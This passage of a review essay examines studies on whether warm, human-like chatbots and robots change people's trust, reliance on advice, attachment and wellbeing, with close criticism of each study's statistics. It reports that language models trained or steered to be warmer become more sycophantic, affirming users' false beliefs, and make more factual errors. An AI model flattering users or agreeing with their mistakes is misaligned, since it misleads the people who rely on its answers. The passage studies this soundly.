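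Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risks of human-like chatbots depend on culture. Their data make this a reasonable idea to test, but don't yet justify giving Brazilian users a more human-like chatbot than Japanese users.

### More human but not more trusted

Two other experiments changed how human a machine seemed while keeping its performance the same. In Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), *Talking body*, participants watched a three-minute video in which a travel assistant called Otto successfully planned a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, and had one of four voices. The researchers recruited 800 people but based their main conclusions on the roughly 590 who heard the three voices that worked as intended. (The fourth was a distorted human voice that many viewers found unpleasant or unclear.)

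Viewers found Otto more human with a real human voice or a modern AI-generated voice than with an older computer voice. Oddly, they also rated Otto as slightly more human when its body was a speaker than when it was a humanoid robot. But their trust in Otto, measured by ratings of its competence, benevolence and integrity, didn't vary detectably with its body (p = 0.85) or its voice (p = 0.30). On a second trust scale, which covered how functional, helpful and reliable Otto was, the effect of voice narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so voice may still have a small effect on that kind of trust.

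Trust was already high, with a median of 6 out of 7 in most groups. The assistant had just booked a whole holiday without a mistake, so a better voice had little room to raise trust further.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, varied only what people were told about language models. In November 2024 they showed US adults without a background in computing one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated to what extent the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

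The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It also made language models seem more human-like (2.62 against 2.15). But people who had seen it trusted the models' output less than people who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). The machine-video and no-video groups had trust ratings in between, so the tool video may have raised trust as much as the companion video lowered it.

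Nine months later, Chen and colleagues used the same videos in a study of another 604 people, who then answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing answers from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. Participants chose Theta's answer 77% of the time after the companion video, 74% after the tool video, 75% after the machine video and 76% with no video. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

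The videos did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself. For example, one answer included both the claim that divers can visit a sunken city and the claim that the government has banned diving there. People who had seen the machine video agreed with self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. They agreed with consistent answers slightly more often than average (87% against 85%), so the video may have made them more attentive rather than generally more suspicious.

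The study has an important limitation as evidence on personality, because participants learned about language models in general and then read prepared answers from Theta that were not designed to convey a personality. Believing that such models can be companions may affect trust differently from talking to a chatbot that acts like one. But Chen and colleagues showed that people can come to see more of a mind in a machine without relying on it detectably more.

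### Why a correlation doesn't settle the question

In many studies, people who find a machine more human also trust it more. Human-likeness may cause that trust, but at least three other explanations are possible. People may see more human qualities in a machine because they already trust it. A feature such as a clear answer may make the machine seem both more human and more trustworthy. Or some people may give high ratings on every question.

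Researchers often try to go further with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. They randomly assign people to a plain or a human-like version, and then multiply two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

Here *a* is how much the human-like version raises ratings of human-likeness, and *b* is how much trust rises with each point of human-likeness among people who met the same version. The rest of the effect on trust is called the direct effect. Oberhofer and colleagues used a longer chain of this kind for the outgoing robot Jamie.

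As in that study, random assignment supports a but not b, which is only a correlation. An invented example with four people shows how badly this can go wrong:

| Version | Rater | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Strict | 2 | 4 |
| Plain | Generous | 3 | 5 |
| Human-like | Strict | 3 | 4 |
| Human-like | Generous | 4 | 5 |

The human-like version raises human-likeness by one point, so a = 1. Within each version, the person who gives one more point for human-likeness also gives one more point for trust, so b = 1. The analysis therefore gives an indirect effect of 1 × 1 = 1 point, which suggests that seeming human greatly increases trust. Yet average trust is 4.5 with both versions, so the analysis also gives a direct effect of −1, which cancels the indirect effect. A researcher might explain this negative effect as a hidden drawback of human-like design. But the version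 has no effect on trust, and b reflects only how generously each person rates.

A larger sample wouldn't help, since a thousand strict and generous raters would produce the same result with more apparent certainty. Measuring the proposed intermediate step more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026), for example, randomly assigned people to an AI health adviser with many or few human-like features and measured social presence as the step between the features and trust. This design can show that the features change social presence, but not that social presence changes trust.

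A better experiment would vary human-likeness separately from personality. Half of the participants could use a warm chatbot and half a neutral one that gives the same facts and advice. Within each half, randomly chosen participants would see regular reminders that a program is generating the text, worded so as not to suggest that its answers are worse. The reminders should shrink the warm version's advantage in trust if warmth works by making the chatbot seem human, and leave it about the same if warmth works in some other way.

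The experimenter would have to check that the reminders make the chatbot seem less human without changing how competent or friendly it seems. If they also made it seem less capable, the result would be as hard to interpret as before. It would be best to run this check on a separate group, since asking people whether a chatbot seems human might itself affect how much they trust it.

The experiment would need many people because it compares two differences. Suppose warmth normally raises trust by d = 0.3. If the reminders removed that advantage completely, the experiment would need about 1,400 people, 350 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they removed only half of it, the experiment would need about 5,600. The smaller experiment is feasible, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 people.

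## From rated trust to reliance on advice, and over-trust

Rated trust matters mainly because it might change what people do. A patient who rates her trust in a health chatbot 6 out of 7 takes no risk until she acts on its advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use the term "over-reliance" for both following a machine when it is wrong and handing it a decision that people should have kept. One of their examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented.

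### Counting two kinds of mistake

An experimenter who knows the right answers can measure how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers

Suppose an assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions, and that people who reject its answer get half of those questions right by themselves. Users of a warm version accept more of its answers than users of a neutral one (all the figures are invented):

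| | Neutral version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Over-reliance | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance | 20/80 = 25% | 12/80 = 15% |
| Answers rejected | 32 | 18 |
| Rejected questions that users get right | 16 | 9 |
| Total correct | 60 + 16 = 76 | 68 + 9 = 77 |

Over-reliance rises steeply, but total accuracy hardly changes because users of the warm version also reject fewer right answers. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would conclude that warmth did no harm. But the harm depends on the consequences of the mistakes, so six more accepted errors matter little in a pub quiz and a great deal if the questions are about drug doses.

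The result also depends on how often the assistant is right. If it were right on only 50 of 100 questions and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, users of the neutral version would get about 59 questions right and users of the warm version about 54. At these rates, the warm version improves users' accuracy only if the assistant is right more than 75% of the time.

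Many decisions have no right answer. For these, researchers can count how many of the people who first disagreed with the machine change their minds after hearing its advice. This measures reliance but can't show whether the reliance was a mistake. A four-week UK trial, described in the next section, used self-reported reliance, which is a questionnaire answer rather than a choice. People did make a choice in the ten-country research's money game, but it was about entrusting points to a chatbot rather than following its advice.

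### Cheerful answers with a search engine at hand

The quiz on dolphins and other facts suits these measures well, because every participant saw three right and three wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues report their results as regression coefficients, which are hard to picture, but the coefficients can be turned into rough percentages. For wrong answers, the log-odds that a typical participant accepts one are −0.60 with the neutral chatbot and −0.60 + 0.72 = 0.12 with the cheerful one. Doing the same for right answers gives:

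| Chance of accepting the chatbot's answer | Neutral | Cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| When it is wrong (over-reliance) | 35% | 53% |
| When it is right | 75% | 85% |

By these estimates, cheerfulness raised over-reliance by about 18 points and lowered under-reliance by about 10. Both estimates are imprecise. For wrong answers, the 95% interval runs from nearly no change (1.1 times the odds of agreement) to almost four times the odds. Across all six answers, cheerfulness multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.6, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). It had no detectable effect on accuracy.

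The regressions also adjust for ratings people gave after each answer, including how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. If the cheerful tone made questions seem easier for the chatbot, this adjustment would hide part of the tone's effect.

The option of searching the web did not reliably protect people. A browser extension that recorded their visits showed that 82 of the 199 opened ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 on none, so checking was mostly a personal habit. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, which makes sense because they had no way of knowing it was wrong.

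Cheerfulness had no detectable effect on checking either, but this result is very uncertain. The odds of opening a web page with the cheerful chatbot could have been anywhere from a tenth to three times the odds with the neutral one.

General trust in chatbots predicted behaviour better. A participant one standard deviation more trusting than another had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer and was much less likely to open a web page. However, participants rated their trust after the quiz, so they may have described themselves as more trusting partly because they had just accepted the chatbot's answers.

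Yazan and colleagues suggest that when people's sources conflict, a chatbot's warmth sways their decision without their noticing. Their evidence is that only seven of the 199 participants mentioned its warmth when explaining how they decided what to believe, and four of those seven held it against the chatbot. But the other participants' not mentioning warmth is equally consistent with it having no influence on them.

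Most people who began the survey gave up when they learned they had to install the browser extension. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two chatbots fair. But people willing to let a researcher track their browsing may be more trusting than average, so the over-reliance rates themselves may not apply to ordinary users.

### An assistant that disagreed with the experts

In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues varied tailoring as well as warmth. A tailored assistant mentioned the user's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. Each of the four versions had about 100 users. The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, but it never recommended a decision. The researchers therefore counted users as following the assistant if they switched from approving the budget to rejecting it.

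| Assistant | Initial approvers who switched to rejection | Average fall in confidence in the experts (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 60% | 11.5 |
| Neutral, tailored | 54% | 4.4 |
| Warm, not tailored | 58% | 4.0 |
| Warm, tailored | 56% | 8.2 |

The differences in switching could easily be due to chance (p = 0.91). The confidence results are harder to interpret because tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the assistant less persuasive by about the same amount, but the assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the one with neither. Averaged over tailored and untailored assistants, warmth lowered persuasion by only 1.9 points, with an interval from 6.5 points lower to 2.8 points higher, so these results don't show that warm assistants are generally less persuasive.

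Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and that references to someone's hobbies may have seemed odd from an otherwise neutral assistant, but they tested neither explanation. The interaction between warmth and tailoring was also somewhat smaller than the smallest one their sample could reliably detect, so another experiment might not find it.

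To test whether warmth affected decisions through trust, the researchers measured emotional trust (feeling comfortable about relying on the assistant) and what they call competent trust, although its three questions are about honesty, integrity and lack of bias. The estimated effect of warmth on decisions through both kinds of trust was −0.01 in standardised units, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.03. People with higher competent trust were more likely to follow the assistant (p = 0.04), but warmth didn't detectably change trust or reliance.

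Everyone in the experiment talked to an assistant between their two decisions, so some of those who switched might have changed their minds anyway. Inconsistency probably explains little of the switching, though, because only about 10% of those who first rejected the budget later accepted it. More basically, the experiment can't show over-reliance, because the fictional budget had no correct answer. It does show that people defer readily to an assistant, warm or not.

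At first sight the quiz and the budget decision disagree about whether warmth affects reliance. Putting both on the same scale makes the conflict look smaller. A log-odds coefficient converts to a d if one multiplies it by √3/π, or about 0.55:

quiz, wrong answers: 0.72 × 0.55 ≈ 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.75)

The corresponding figure for the untailored assistant in the budget decision is about −0.08 (interval −0.40 to 0.23). A true effect of 0.1 or 0.2 would be consistent with both experiments' results but too small for either experiment to detect reliably.

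### Friendly and scientific health advice

A chatbot's manner might affect reliance by changing how often people check its sources. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem tested this in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (2026), with 57 people at Delft University of Technology. Each participant clicked through a scripted conversation of three exchanges about coffee and heart health with either a friendly or a scientific search assistant. The friendly one used emojis, jokes and informal language, while the scientific one used statistics and technical terms. Every reply included two links to sources, and one reply contained a factual error that wasn't in the sources.

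Degachi and colleagues expected that the scientific assistant would sound more certain and that people would therefore check it less and agree with it more. They found no significant difference in agreement, accuracy or any of four dimensions of trust. But the experiment had fewer than 30 people in each group and one error per person, so it couldn't have detected a moderate difference in over-reliance. If 60% of each group had accepted the error, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −25 to +25 percentage points.

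Agreement was also a rough measure of reliance here. Participants answered true-or-false questions after the conversation, and one person reached the right answer by reasoning from the assistant's wrong figure for caffeine. Others drew the wrong conclusion from correct information.

The abstract presents persona design as a promising way to influence how often people use source pages, because participants loaded the pages more often with the friendly assistant (p = 0.007). But 38 of the 57 participants opened no links, and four loaded pages more than 20 times each. Those four made at least two-fifths of the roughly 200 page loads, so the result depends heavily on which assistant they happened to get.

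The statistical model makes this worse. It assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean for people with the same characteristics. Across the whole sample, the mean was 3.6 and the variance was about 58. When counts vary this much more than the model assumes, its p-values tend to be far too small. The model also estimated 18 quantities from 57 people, and its coefficient for the scientific assistant was −71. That coefficient implies multiplying the expected number of page loads by about 10⁻³¹ for some users, which suggests that the model was fitting a handful of individuals. The assistant's manner alone had no significant effect on a simpler measure, the number of different links people opened.

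The pattern was reversed among people with low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information), who opened more links with the scientific assistant. Degachi and colleagues suggest that designers could make the assistant colder and more scientific for these users whenever its answer is uncertain. But this group contained only 17 people, divided between two assistants, which is too few to guide the design of a health service.

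The participants' comments may be more useful than the regression. Some said that links raised their trust even though they hadn't opened any. So whatever its manner, a chatbot that lists its sources can seem more trustworthy to people who never check whether those sources support what it says.

### When warmth changes the advice itself

These three experiments held the chatbot's facts or arguments fixed, but a company that makes a chatbot warmer may also change its answers. The best evidence for this is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the published version of the warmth-training research described earlier. The researchers trained five language models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on friendlier rewrites of about 3,700 chatbot replies, then gave the original and warm models the same questions on general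 knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models made more errors on all four sets. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average and doesn't represent the typical effect. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the set, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

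Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 7.0 points. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

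The researchers also tested sycophancy, which they define as affirming users' beliefs whether or not they are correct. They added a false belief to each question, such as asking for the capital of France and then suggesting London. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points. Roughly seven of those points were there without the false belief, so the warm models' additional tendency to agree with a mistaken user accounts for about four. The gap also widened, to 11.9 points, when the user mentioned feeling sad but stated no belief.

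A warm answer can also mislead without being plainly false. In its summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a hoax that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models identify this claim as a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried written instructions instead of training on three models. The losses of accuracy were smaller and less consistent, although one model lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. The size of the effect in today's chatbots is unknown, because all five models are now old and the emotional remarks were stock sentences attached to test questions. But the problem does occur outside the laboratory. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it had made the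 model more sycophantic.

No users took part in this research, so it provides no evidence about trust or reliance. It matters here because warmth could harm users even if it changed neither. Take the neutral assistant from the invented example and suppose that warmth training makes it wrong on 27 questions in 100 instead of 20. Users trust it exactly as before, and still accept 75% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones:

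wrong answers accepted: 0.40 × 27 ≈ 11, up from 8

total correct: 0.75 × 73 + ½ × (0.25 × 73 + 0.60 × 27) ≈ 72, down from 76

A trust questionnaire and the over-reliance rate would both show no change. The rate stays at 40% because the number of wrong answers users accept has grown in proportion to the number of wrong answers given, so the harm can be seen only by counting the errors.

Sycophancy is even harder to detect. If a user already thinks that antibiotics cure colds and her chatbot agrees, she has little reason to check. Researchers who measure reliance by how often people change their minds would not count her as relying on the chatbot, because she never disagreed with it. But she may have become more confident, and she has lost a chance to learn that she was wrong. Researchers could detect this by asking people for their answers and confidence before and after the advice, and by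 including questions that people often get wrong.

### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known experiments on over-trust in robots gave people reason to doubt the machine. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, which it did badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot, whose sign identified it as an emergency guide, pointed towards a different exit from the one people had come in by. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

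Robinette and colleagues also ran smaller exploratory tests with other kinds of failure. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people didn't go back out the way they had come in. These tests come closer to showing over-reliance in the strict sense, because following the robot in the main experiment wasn't clearly a mistake.

The main result conflicts with the same group's work mentioned earlier, in which people who saw a robot perform poorly became less willing to use it for guidance. Smoke and an alarm leave little time to think, and a person who doesn't know the building may prefer any confident direction to none. Participants may also have been partly trusting the researchers, because they assumed the university wouldn't let a robot lead them into real danger.

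Salem and colleagues (2015) studied a calmer setting in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* Forty people visited a home where a companion robot either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then asked them to do odd things, such as throw away unopened letters and pour orange juice on a plant. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not substantially affect whether they did as it asked. The type of request mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone.

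This is one of the clearest cases in robot research of people's behaviour not matching their trust ratings, but the experiment was small. If 80% of people in each group had complied, the interval around the difference would have been about 25 percentage points either way, so the experiment may have missed a moderate effect of the faults. Someone who pours juice on a plant at a robot's request may also only be playing along with a strange experiment, without believing that the plant needs juice.

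Both teams varied how well the robot performed, not its personality. The "personality" in the subtitle of Salem and colleagues' paper is the participants'. Both teams' experiments show that people may obey a robot they have good reason to doubt, even if it wasn't designed to be charming, but they provide no evidence that a friendly manner makes this more likely. Since everyone followed Robinette and colleagues' robot, a friendlier one couldn't have attracted more followers in the same emergency.

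To find out whether personality adds to the risk, an experimenter would need a task in which only some people follow a plain robot's bad advice. For example, visitors could look for a room in an unfamiliar building with help from a robot that sometimes points the wrong way. Half would meet a robot that greets them warmly, and half would meet one that only gives directions but has the same body, sign and record of mistakes. If 40% of people followed the plain robot when it was wrong and 55% followed the friendly one, the experimenter would need about 170 misdirected people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times as many people as took part in either of these robot experiments.

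## Emotional closeness and dependence over weeks of use

Researchers can use a quiz or a fire alarm to test within minutes whether people rely on a machine, but closeness and dependence take longer to develop. Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, so the machine was still new to its users. Over several weeks, people might grow closer to a friendly chatbot, or they might tire of its jokes and compliments. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this with a month of conversations in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

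### Setting friendliness like a dose

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user, much as a drug trial varies the dose. By "relationship-seeking" they mean a manner that includes humour, displays of emotion, claims of human experiences, talk about itself and signs of personal interest in the user. They produced it with a steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's internal activations. At one layer of the model, the calculation becomes

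new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. To find v, the researchers used about 16,000 examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a distant one. They adjusted v until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. They did not change the model itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The model was most relationship-seeking at λ = +1, behaved as usual at 0, and was cold and formal at −1.

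This method gives finer control than a written instruction, and users can't easily undo it. When simulated users asked the model to behave differently halfway through a conversation (such as "act more like a tool"), the steered model's relationship-seeking score changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

However, steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, while its scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2–5% of normal over the range used in the trial. The trial only used values from −1 to +1, but its friendlier versions probably still agreed with people more often. People may feel understood by such a chatbot partly because it agrees with them, a problem that also affects experiments on agreeableness.

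The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each person talked to one of five versions of the chatbot (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people per version, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started the conversations reached the final session. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey roughly a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two provide weaker evidence than comparisons within the main trial.

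### Closeness after four weeks

Each week, participants rated how much they agreed with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress, and it was 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. The table shows other ratings, with the effect of discussing emotional topics for comparison.

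| Rating (0–100) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Self-reported reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

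The friendlier versions made people feel more understood and see the chatbot more as a friend, but did not make them feel more helped. Their effect on reliance was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). The reliance measure combined two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and one about having used its information or advice. The first is closer to longing than to reliance, and neither measures whether the advice was good.

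The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the chatbot's manner. The questionnaire may explain part of that difference, since someone who has spent the week debating tax policy has less reason to want to discuss her problems with the chatbot. Still, a company worried about reliance may need to consider what people use its chatbot for as well as how it talks.

Memory made little difference, although many designers consider it essential to a relationship. People noticed it, rating the chatbot 84 out of 100 for remembering earlier conversations, compared with 33 without memory. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, and it made the chatbot seem only 3 points more like a friend. Even without memory, friendlier versions of the chatbot seemed to remember more than less friendly ones.

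All of these effects compare warm versions with deliberately cold ones. Kirk and colleagues averaged the results for λ = 0.5 and 1 and subtracted the average for −0.5 and −1. They left out the unsteered model (λ = 0) because users could more easily change its usual manner through conversation. The comparison is sound, but it can't separate the closeness added by warmth from the closeness lost to coldness. As with rated trust, this distinction matters to a company whose chatbot is already friendly.

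Attachment and engagement both peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at full strength. Ratings in the trip-planning experiment were also highest at a moderate level, although that experiment varied all five personality traits at once. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the median 2025 model at about 0.28 on their scale. They note that this is close to the setting with the largest effects, though it is nearly as close to 0 as to 0.5. The estimate also relies on another language model to score replies to 100 prompts, and it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

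### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it). The two usually go together, but a person can reach for her phone dozens of times a day and enjoy it less each time. In severe addictions, people keep seeking a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure and is plainly harming them.

Kirk and colleagues argue that how much users like a relationship-seeking chatbot begins to separate from how much they want it. In the first session, the friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session their lead had shrunk to 4 points. Separation distress rose over the same month, somewhat faster with the friendlier versions.

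The fall in liking has two causes of about equal size. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, this gives

0.17 × 19 ≈ 3.2 points lost by the friendlier versions

0.19 × 19 ≈ 3.6 points gained by the colder versions

People grew a little tired of the friendly chatbot and came to appreciate the formal one. A single-session experiment would have overestimated the long-term appeal of friendliness. This matters in practice because developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences after short exchanges.

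The evidence on wanting is less clear. Sadness at the end of the week is a questionable measure of wanting, since people also feel sad when something merely pleasant ends. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid activity that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Pay can't explain the difference in distress between versions, because everyone earned the same rate. But the published coefficients imply that this difference was already about 4.7 points in the first week and reached about 7.4 in the fourth. Most of the effect on attachment was therefore present in the first week, and its later growth was only just significant (p = 0.045).

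One would also expect the thrill to fade and the bond to grow in a good friendship. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a healthy relationship should deepen, whereas people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, especially with the friendlier versions. This argument is reasonable, but people also felt less understood by the colder versions, so part of the decline may come from repeating the same exercise for a month.

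To look at individuals, the researchers classified participants by whether their liking and their separation distress rose or fell:

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% whose liking fell while their distress rose as showing signals of dependency formation. But if liking and distress had changed independently, one would expect even more people in this group. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and distress rose for 68.2%, so the expected share is

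0.411 × 0.682 ≈ 28%

Liking and wanting moved together more often than chance would predict. The classification also uses only the direction of each change, so it counts someone who liked the chatbot slightly less and felt slightly sadder about the study ending as showing a signal of dependency. The 23% figure shouldn't be quoted as the share of people who were becoming dependent.

The comparison between versions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person will fit this pattern for every 23 who use a friendlier version instead of a colder one, a difference of about 4 percentage points (roughly 25% against 21%). The difference was about 9 points between people who discussed emotional topics with a friendlier version and those who discussed politics with a colder one. The evidence is stronger for the second difference (p = 0.002) than for the first (p = 0.025), but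 both results come from one-sided tests, which look only for an increase and so give smaller p-values than two-sided tests would.

### Saying goodbye

Because all these measures are questionnaire answers, Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end of the study they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44 per cent chose to do it. They had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real.

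The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session (roughly 44% against 28%). However, people who finish a month of daily sessions may be more patient or conscientious than those who sign up for a single session, and their longer contact gave them more reason to say goodbye.

Friendlier versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than colder ones on average (p = 0.39). Goodbyes were most common at moderate friendliness, as the attachment ratings would suggest, but they were also fairly common with the coldest version. Some people may have said goodbye to that version because they were curious about how it would react. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to it felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions. So the one behavioural measure only partly supports the idea that a friendly manner makes people more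 attached.

### No detectable benefit to wellbeing

If people become attached to a chatbot that makes their lives better, there may be little to worry about. The friendlier versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the colder ones, but this advantage faded over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combination of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or on social health (loneliness and social contact). The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (interval −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals exclude all but a very small average benefit or harm from the chatbot's manner, at least over one month in a general sample.

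Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). The emotional group was no worse off than people who had only a single session, while the politics group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have displaced something more useful without being harmful themselves. This explanation is tentative because it relies on comparing groups from different studies. One figure also seems to be a misprint, since the paper gives the politics group's advantage as 0.09 with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, which isn't centred on 0.09.

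The main trial had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one helps or harms people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants did this daily for 21 days, and Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. With about 90 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit or harm of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

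### Assigned use and chosen use

Another four-week trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied dependence directly. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of the chatbot (ordinary text, a professional voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). The engaging voice comes closest to a designed personality, and its instructions changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded.

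The published accounts of this trial differ on whether the assigned conditions mattered. In the March 2025 version, people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people assigned to text. The differences were tiny, and for dependence they were at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The analysis compared people who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time. In another abstract, on the Media Lab's website, Fang and colleagues report finding no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

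The adjustment for time makes the earlier result hard to trust. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.4. The adjustment therefore compares an average voice user who spends six minutes a day with an unusually keen text user who spends the same time. This makes the voice look good, because the text user was probably more inclined to become attached in the first place. If the engaging voice leads people to talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, the adjustment also hides part of the harm that the voice causes. Without the adjustment, the random assignment gives a fair comparison.

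Both accounts report that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the month, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's scores at the start, but they didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so something other than the chatbot could explain the result. Someone going through a breakup, for example, might talk to a chatbot more and also become lonelier that month, whatever the chatbot does. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it. This is among the few pieces of evidence on the supposed link between trust and attachment, but something else could explain this correlation too.

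Loneliness fell slightly across the sample, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and average emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 out of 5. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a companion.

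Observational studies of people who choose to use AI companions also find a link with loneliness. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which then seemed to make them lonelier later. The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts on Reddit showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. In interviews, many users said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup, so at least some of the distress came before they started using it.

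### An exercise adviser and a home robot

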